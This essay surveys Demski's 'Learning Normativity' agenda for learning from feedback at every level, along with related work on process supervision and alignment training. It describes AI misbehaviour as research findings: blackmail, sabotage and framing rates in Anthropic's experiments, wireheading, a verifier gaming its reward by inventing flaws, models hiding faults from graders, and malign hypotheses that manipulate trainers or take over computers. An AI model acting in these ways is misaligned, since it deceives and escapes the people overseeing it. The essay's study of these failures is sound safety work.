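One good comment about how to learn can teach the robot more than any number of observations. After it sees Ruth choose tea on a thousand more mornings, its probability that she prefers tea is still *r*. If *r* is 50%, it has learned nothing about what she likes. If somebody then convinces it that Ruth is 95% likely to be rational, it becomes 95% sure that she prefers tea, without seeing her make another choice.

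Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2020), in *'Less Than One'-Shot Learning*, showed how soft labels can make a few examples go further. For example, take a green banana labelled "60% unripe, 40% ripe" and a brown one labelled "60% overripe, 40% ripe". To classify a third banana, the system blends the two labels, giving more weight to the banana with the closer colour. If *x* is how far the new banana is from green to brown, on a scale from 0 to 1, the scores are:

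- unripe: 0.6(1 − *x*)
- ripe: 0.4
- overripe: 0.6*x*

"Ripe" has the highest score when *x* is between one third and two thirds. The system has learned three categories from two bananas, even though "ripe" was not the most likely category for either one.

With carefully designed labels, two examples can separate any finite number of categories, but only if the categories lie roughly along a line. *One Line To Rule Them All* (2021) states this limitation, notes that nobody had yet developed a practical algorithm, and proposes one that finds categories that happen to line up and then designs labels for them. Whoever writes the labels must already know where the categories are, so the method encodes existing knowledge in fewer examples. It does not show that a machine could work out a fifth-level standard from a few third-level comments, and nobody has shown that such standards lie even roughly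 along a line.

Shah asked how feedback at one level could reach the others, and Demski worked through an example in the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*. In the robot's case, somebody might say that a choice Ruth makes half asleep reveals little about what she likes. This is a third-level judgement because it concerns how to learn her values. It goes into the common pool of feedback, and candidate systems that disagree with it become less likely to be selected.

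Demski expects the causes of those candidates' errors to extend beyond the third level. A neural network uses some of the same internal parts for several levels, and a compact program reuses its code. The surviving candidates will therefore probably assign a lower probability to Ruth valuing tea, at the second level, and be more likely to offer her coffee, at the first. The comment also affects higher levels, because it is an example of good judgement about learning methods, a fourth-level skill. The fifth level should rate highly fourth-level standards that would produce such comments, the sixth should rate highly such a fifth level, and so on.

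The argument is reasonable but limited. Shared parts make the comment likely to change something at other levels, but they don't guarantee that the change will be correct, and a mistaken comment would spread the same way. The evidence also gets weaker at higher levels, because many different fifth-level standards would approve of the same remark about sleepy choices.

### Do designers need every level?

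Shah doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels, because when they think about how to think, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski replied that the system only has to be *able* to take feedback at any level, and can generalise to levels where it gets none. Shah asked what the point was of handling feedback that never comes, and whether Demski would be happy with a system that stopped at level five if people turned out to be unable to comment on level six or above.

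Demski said it would depend on the reason. If people can't keep six levels in mind at once, the system should reason as if it had feedback from people with better working memories, provided people agree these would be better reasoners. Extrapolating only from what people do would copy their incompetence at high levels. The system could also assume that people usually endorse the way they reason, and learn from the exceptions when that assumption is unsafe. Shah came to agree that nobody should fix the number of levels in advance, but still questioned the particular design.

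Shah also thought a good enough interpretation of feedback might be enough. If a system learned a decent notion of being helpful, or of being "corrigible", meaning open to correction, then "we're probably fine". Demski answered that corrigibility itself involves many levels, since a corrigible system has to be cautious about whether its values are right and also about whether it really is corrigible. Shah accepted that a self-modifying system must preserve such a property at every level, but thought ordinary training might produce it, since people apply similar rules of thumb at all levels without any special scheme. If corrigibility proved too difficult, designers could start with a list of approved situations, have the system fall back on a safe default everywhere else, and lengthen the list over time.

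They disagreed mainly about how far ahead to plan. Shah preferred to notice when a method fails, fix it and carry on, as with the Boltzmann model. This works only if the failure can be fixed, so a system must not be able to behave well until it is too late to stop it. Demski thought that repeated repairs would lead to the same approach as planning ahead would. Designers get tired of writing safe behaviour by hand, so they write a loss function. Then they get tired of improving loss functions, so they turn to value learning, and eventually they will want to automate the whole sequence.

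Demski also worried that designers might underestimate a system. GPT-3 could imitate many kinds of people, so it probably contained more knowledge than any one imitation showed. Safety tools that work for a system five times as intelligent as a person are useful only if somebody can tell that the system isn't ten times as intelligent. Shah replied that tools might keep working across many orders of magnitude of computing power.

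Demski conceded that the criteria were a vision of something interesting, written without much thought about whether they were necessary. But Demski still defended learning at all levels as necessary unless someone finds a real solution at some fixed level, and accepted that such a solution might make the agenda redundant. That seems the right way to treat these three demands. The regress is a real problem, and a learner that handled every level would be a way out of it, but that doesn't make it the only way out.

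### What happened when Claude gave advice

Experiments at Anthropic offer some evidence about transfer between levels, although they were not designed to test Demski's agenda. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The starting model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

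They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI resisted temptation, but this only reduced the rate to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

They then tried examples in which the *user* faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Training on this data matched the best earlier result with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without that rewriting the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

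In Demski's terms, lessons about how to judge conduct seem to have improved the model's own conduct, which is transfer from the second level to the first. But giving advice is also a kind of conduct, so this may be ordinary generalisation from one task to another. People chose the constitution and the training method, and the model couldn't revise how it learned from either. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about transfer to higher levels.

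Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from a similar approach. On realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two companies used different models and documents, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that transfer from documents to behaviour is unreliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, and argues that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability work to anticipate how its training will shape models' alignment and to catch misbehaviour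 during training and use.

Anthropic's work on blackmail also gives some support to Shah's plan to repair methods as they fail. The company noticed the problem, traced it largely to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chat, and greatly reduced it without a system that learns at every level. But the plan depends on noticing failures, which is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for people to check.

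## Feedback on how the system reasons, and whether one system can meet every demand

Demski's last three demands are about checking a system's reasoning as well as its results. Process-Level Feedback lets people tell a system that a way of thinking is bad without showing that it leads to bad answers. Feedback on results alone can't rule out some bad ways of thinking, because they are consistent with every result.

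In the comments on *Learning Normativity*, Demski gives the example of the model of reward behind wireheading, in which reward comes from a button rather than from somebody's values. Suppose a supervisor uses a button to train a cleaning robot. If the supervisor rewards a dirty room by mistake, only the button model predicts the reward. If the supervisor catches the robot reaching for the button and withholds the reward, the button model predicts that too, because nobody pressed the button. Nothing the supervisor does with the button can be evidence against this model, but a supervisor who could comment on the models themselves could reject it, even though it predicts better. The same is true of the theory that Ruth wants whatever she says she wants.

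Alignment researchers usually separate outer alignment (choosing the right objective) from inner alignment (ensuring the trained system pursues it). Inner alignment fails if training favours a malign hypothesis, a candidate model that scores well while pursuing an aim of its own. Demski argues that process-level feedback blurs the distinction between outer and inner alignment, because people could then judge the system's internal workings in the same way as its outputs.

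### Why deleting bad hypotheses is too weak

A Bayesian learner can already take feedback about a hypothesis. If somebody rejects the hypothesis, the learner sets its probability to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose A1 and A2 are programs that share most of their code, B is unrelated, and somebody finds that A1 is malign.

| Hypothesis | Before | After deleting A1 | If the shared code is 80% likely to be at fault |
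|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| A2 | 30% | 43% | 13% |
| B | 40% | 57% | 87% |

Deleting A1 makes the learner *more* confident in A2, even though someone has just rejected A1, which is the most similar to A2. The last column shows a more sensible response. If the code they share is 80% likely to be at fault, the learner cuts A2's weight from 30 to 6, leaving A2 with 6/46 of the total weight, or 13%.

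Demski makes this point about Solomonoff induction, in which many programs begin with the same instructions. Rejecting one should lower the probability of the others, but it raises it instead. People would have to find and reject every malign program by hand. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* describes this as a hole in Bayesian learning theory, which guarantees good predictions of observations but has no similar guarantee for learning from feedback on hypotheses. Learned Generalisation of Process Feedback requires something like the last column.

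### A judge that nobody judges

To get that column, the learner needs a way to work out why A1 was bad. An obvious design adds a second level of hypotheses, which predict whether people would call a first-level hypothesis malign. People label some first-level hypotheses, and the second level uses those labels to predict the rest.

But a second-level hypothesis could agree with every label so far and still approve a dangerous program that nobody has examined. People couldn't reject the hypothesis for that, because this design only takes their comments on the first level. Demski sees no reason to expect fewer malign hypotheses at the second level than at the first, and a third level would have the same problem. Whole-Process Feedback therefore requires that people be able to comment on every adaptive part of the system.

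One commenter thought a couple of people could probably solve this by working on it part-time for a few years. In the commenter's design, the system keeps a log of its thoughts, and a component reads the log, judges it and modifies the system, sometimes including the component itself. The commenter acknowledged that this might need too much computing power, or that the component might accidentally remove its own ability to make good changes, but thought both problems could be overcome.

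Demski agreed that the obstacle might not take years to overcome, but still found it awkward. Each hypothesis would include both claims about the world and a way to evaluate hypotheses, so the probability the system gives a hypothesis could depend on the probability it already gives that same hypothesis. Suppose hypothesis C rates D badly, D rates E highly, and E rates C highly. An observation that C predicted well raises C's probability. C's low rating of D then counts for more, so D's probability falls. D's high rating of E now counts for less, so E's probability falls too. But E rates C highly, so C's probability has to change again. Bayes' rule covers only the direct effect of the observation, and Demski found it "quite unclear" how the rest should work.

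The log-reading component gives people something to correct but doesn't answer this question. Jérémy Perret adds that a single level that judges itself would depend heavily on its starting assumptions, and that different self-examining systems need not reach the same conclusions. He also complains that the agenda never defines "process" or "feedback".

Demski admits to three further obstacles:

- **Transparency.** People can't comment on reasoning they can't understand, so the system has to generalise from simple examples to cases that are beyond them.
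- **A benign starting point.** The system interprets the feedback, so one that starts out malign could twist the feedback to suit itself.
- **Running untrusted code.** A learner usually has to run a hypothesis to evaluate it. A malign program with a probability of one in a billion still runs, and might find a way to take over the computer.

Better tools for reading a system's thoughts would help with transparency, but they wouldn't settle how the system should learn from people's comments. Demski described the agenda as an attempt to design the system people would want if they had "magical transparency tools".

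### Grading mathematics step by step

Developers already give feedback on reasoning, mostly in mathematics, where they call it process supervision. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label the steps of AI-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They used about 800,000 of these labels to train a reward model, which then picked the best of many solutions to each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a representative set of test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct. They didn't use the labels to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the feedback didn't change how that model reasoned.

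Human labels are expensive, and some of the cheaper substitutes go back to judging reasoning by its outcome. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that has a model finish a solution many times from a given step, then scores the step by how often the result is correct. A step with bad logic that usually leads to the right answer will get a high score. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model to check steps using only outcome labels. Such methods can produce useful graders, but they can't provide the feedback Demski wanted, which is an independent objection to how the system reasoned when its answer is right.

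*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gets its step labels from Lean, a formal proof checker, rather than from final answers or human graders. An AI model writes a proof in ordinary language and pairs each step with a version in Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepts it. Lean checks the steps in order, and the first step that fails and every step after it count as incorrect. A second model filters out failures that come only from the formal syntax. This produced 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs.

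They used this data to train a small model with 4 billion parameters to check proofs in ordinary language. The training raised the share of 200 new proofs in which the model labelled every step correctly from 48.2% to 74.7%. The same model reached only 60.3% when they trained it on the human labels from 2023. Four much larger commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 71.7% and 80.3% without special training.

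Even these labels aren't fully reliable. In an audit of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, Claude Opus 5 judged 26 of 60 flagged steps to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that most of these were correct steps whose Lean version had failed for formal reasons. The small model still learned a lot from the labels, which is a modest success for No Perfect Feedback.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used feedback on reasoning to train the model that writes the proofs, and ran into Demski's problem of the unjudged judge. They first trained a verifier to find flaws in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on how close its score came to an expert's:

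reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If a proof deserved 0.5, a verifier that gave it 0.5 earned the full reward even if it had invented the flaw it reported. So they trained a meta-verifier to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. An invented flaw could then reduce the reward to zero. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs stayed just as accurate.

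They then trained the proof writer on the verifier's scores. About a quarter of its reward was for assessing its own work honestly. With a lot of computing power, the proof writer solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

However, Shao and colleagues rewarded the meta-verifier for matching experts' scores, the same kind of reward that had let the verifier invent flaws. Nothing checked how the meta-verifier reached its own verdicts. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) similarly uses a meta-verifier to compare the verifier's analysis with experts' judgement. Relying on experts at the top level is sensible in mathematics, but there is still a top level that no further level checks.

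These systems meet Process-Level Feedback for reasoning that a model writes out. They partly meet Learned Generalisation, since the graders extend judgements about some steps to new ones, though they learn about kinds of step rather than kinds of hypothesis inside the model. They don't meet Whole-Process Feedback, because the graders evaluate only text, and penalising visible reasoning can train a model to leave a fault out of what it writes without removing the fault itself. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains simple probes on a model's internal features and uses their outputs as a reward for factual accuracy. But this still rewards the model for correct claims, and people can't use it to object to how a model learns.

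### One design for all nine demands

Demski thinks each of the nine demands can be met separately and is mainly interested in how they work together. *Learning Normativity* therefore ends with a trial design, recursive quantilizers, meant to show that meeting them all at once isn't simply impossible.

A quantilizer is a mild optimiser designed to allow for errors in its value function. Suppose it has a thousand plans drawn from a source that people believe is mostly safe. An ordinary optimiser would take the plan with the highest score, which might be the one that best exploits a mistake in the scoring. A quantilizer set to 10% picks at random from the hundred highest-scoring plans.

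In Demski's design, candidate systems supply the value function, the proposed safe source and the 10%, which is a setting for how hard to optimise. Each candidate contains its own version of all three, along with an answer to the user's question. The design draws three candidates at random and takes the value function from one, the safe source from another and the setting from the third. It then runs a quantilizer with these parts to select a new candidate. It repeats this until another round would leave the mix of candidates unchanged, and the user takes an answer from that mix.

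People give feedback on candidates, and the system adjusts its beliefs about which starting mix to use. This improves on deleting A1, because negative feedback on one candidate also counts against whatever rated that candidate highly.

Demski graded the first version against the agenda:

| Demand | Demski's verdict on the first version |
|---|---|
| No Perfect Feedback | Not addressed directly |
| Uncertain Feedback | Missing, but easy to add |
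| Reinterpretable Feedback | A big failing |
| No Perfect Loss Function | Very significantly addressed |
| Learning at All Levels | Very significantly addressed |
| Between-Level Sharing | Significantly addressed |
| Process-Level Feedback | Significantly addressed |
| Whole-Process Feedback | Somewhat addressed |
| Learned Generalisation of Process Feedback | Significantly addressed |

The verdict on Whole-Process Feedback reflects a problem with the starting mix of candidates. A malign candidate there could select successors that look innocent but contain a subtle bug, and then disappear from later rounds. People who examined the final mix would find nothing to reject. They could reject the malign candidate in the starting mix directly, but because nothing had selected it, their feedback would not generalise to anything else. At this point, the design could offer feedback on the whole process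 or generalisation from that feedback, but not both.

In December 2020, *Recursive Quantilizers II* addressed this along with reinterpretation. People supply the starting source of candidates. The system repeatedly reinterprets a pool of feedback that includes labelled examples of good and bad source code and of bad steps in a running program. Even the first pass can therefore reject a candidate for how it works. Each candidate is evaluated by another from an independent branch, so none evaluates itself.

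Demski says this solves both problems. The quantilizing procedure itself stays fixed, which is acceptable because the demand covers only the parts that adapt. In theory, then, the second version addresses every item. But it still faces the transparency problem, because people must be able to read candidates' code well enough to produce the examples.

### Why Demski came to doubt quantilizers

The same post gives several reasons to doubt that quantilizers are the right starting point. The main one concerns the argument for their safety. Let *c* be the probability that a random option from the safe source is catastrophic, and let *q* be the fraction from which the quantilizer picks. In the worst case, every catastrophic option is in that top fraction, so:

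risk ≤ *c*/*q*

If *c* is 0.1%, one plan in a thousand is catastrophic. If *q* is 10%, the quantilizer picks from the top hundred of every thousand, and the risk is at most 1%. A recursive quantilizer may use the result as the safe source for another round. The limit on the risk is then 1% divided by 10%, which is 10%. After a third round it is 100%, so the argument no longer gives any assurance of safety, though a catastrophe isn't certain.

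Demski thought the total risk might still stay small if each round made the candidates better at recognising catastrophes, because the risk added by each round could then shrink quickly enough. For example, if the first round added 1% and each later round added half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 2%. In a comment, Demski suggested requiring every new candidate to halve the chance of catastrophe, but earlier candidates would have to estimate that chance, and one bad estimate could be catastrophic. Demski had no argument that the improvement would be fast enough.

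The safe source might also be impossible to supply. A candidate has to fit people's feedback closely to stay on track, and very few random candidates will. If only one in a million does, *q* has to be that small, and even with *c* at 0.1%, the formula gives a limit of 1,000. That limit is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Demski expects many of the other candidates to have values that are as coherent as the ones people want, but very different. A bad value function drawn by chance would affect every later round, and the procedure has no way to correct it.

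Demski suggested starting from a system that already works well and sampling only small changes to it. Catastrophic changes might then be rare, but a small change could still make the system prefer a large change later. In the discussion with Shah, Demski also conceded that the scheme might need so much initial competence that supplying it would already require a way to align superhuman intelligence, "making anything else unnecessary".

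A design can therefore have a mechanism for each of the nine demands on the scorecard and still give no assurance that it is safe to run.

### Feedback that can reach anything

Demski returned to the subject in a 2024 essay in the sequence *Pointing at Normativity*, which also contains the original agenda. The essay replaces quantilizers with logical induction, in which the system's beliefs are the prices in a prediction market. Feedback is "complete" if the person training the system can add any trader to this market. An added trader can cancel out another by working out all its trades and making the opposite ones.

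Demski contrasts complete feedback with reinforcement learning, where people give feedback only through rewards and so can't reject the idea that whatever they reward is good. Complete feedback lets them reject that idea and teach the system to distrust approval it gets by manipulating them.

Demski argues that complete feedback is necessary for safety, because any narrower channel leaves some malign hypotheses that no feedback can remove. But it isn't sufficient, since people still have to find those hypotheses and give the right feedback. A hypothesis with enough influence at the start could manipulate the trainer into reinforcing it. Demski also leaves open whether a system could avoid any incentive to manipulate people without gaining an incentive to change itself to ignore feedback it considers corrupt.

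The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objected that logical induction is about beliefs, whereas being open to correction is about desires. In his view, the power to make an AI believe that the sky is green is strange and not obviously useful for safety. Demski replied that beliefs can affect the world when people respond to them, and that users can easily turn a good predictor into an agent by asking it what to do.

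Byrnes's stronger objection was to feedback that works against the rest of training. If training constantly pushes a system towards accurate beliefs and somebody inserts a false one, for example about bioweapons, training may end up working around it. He didn't object to feedback that only chooses between self-fulfilling predictions. If a system will stand up when it expects to stand up, and stay seated when it expects to stay seated, either prediction would be accurate, so training doesn't favour one. Byrnes thought his objection probably didn't apply to large language models.

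Byrnes also questioned whether complete feedback is necessary. Demski's argument assumes that the system considers so many kinds of hypothesis that some of them will be agents with their own aims. Byrnes thought that even a superintelligent system might not need such a wide range. Its model of the world could be as limited as a network of probabilities, while other parts of the system made the decisions. Designers could then keep malign hypotheses out of the world model from the start, without needing feedback to remove them.
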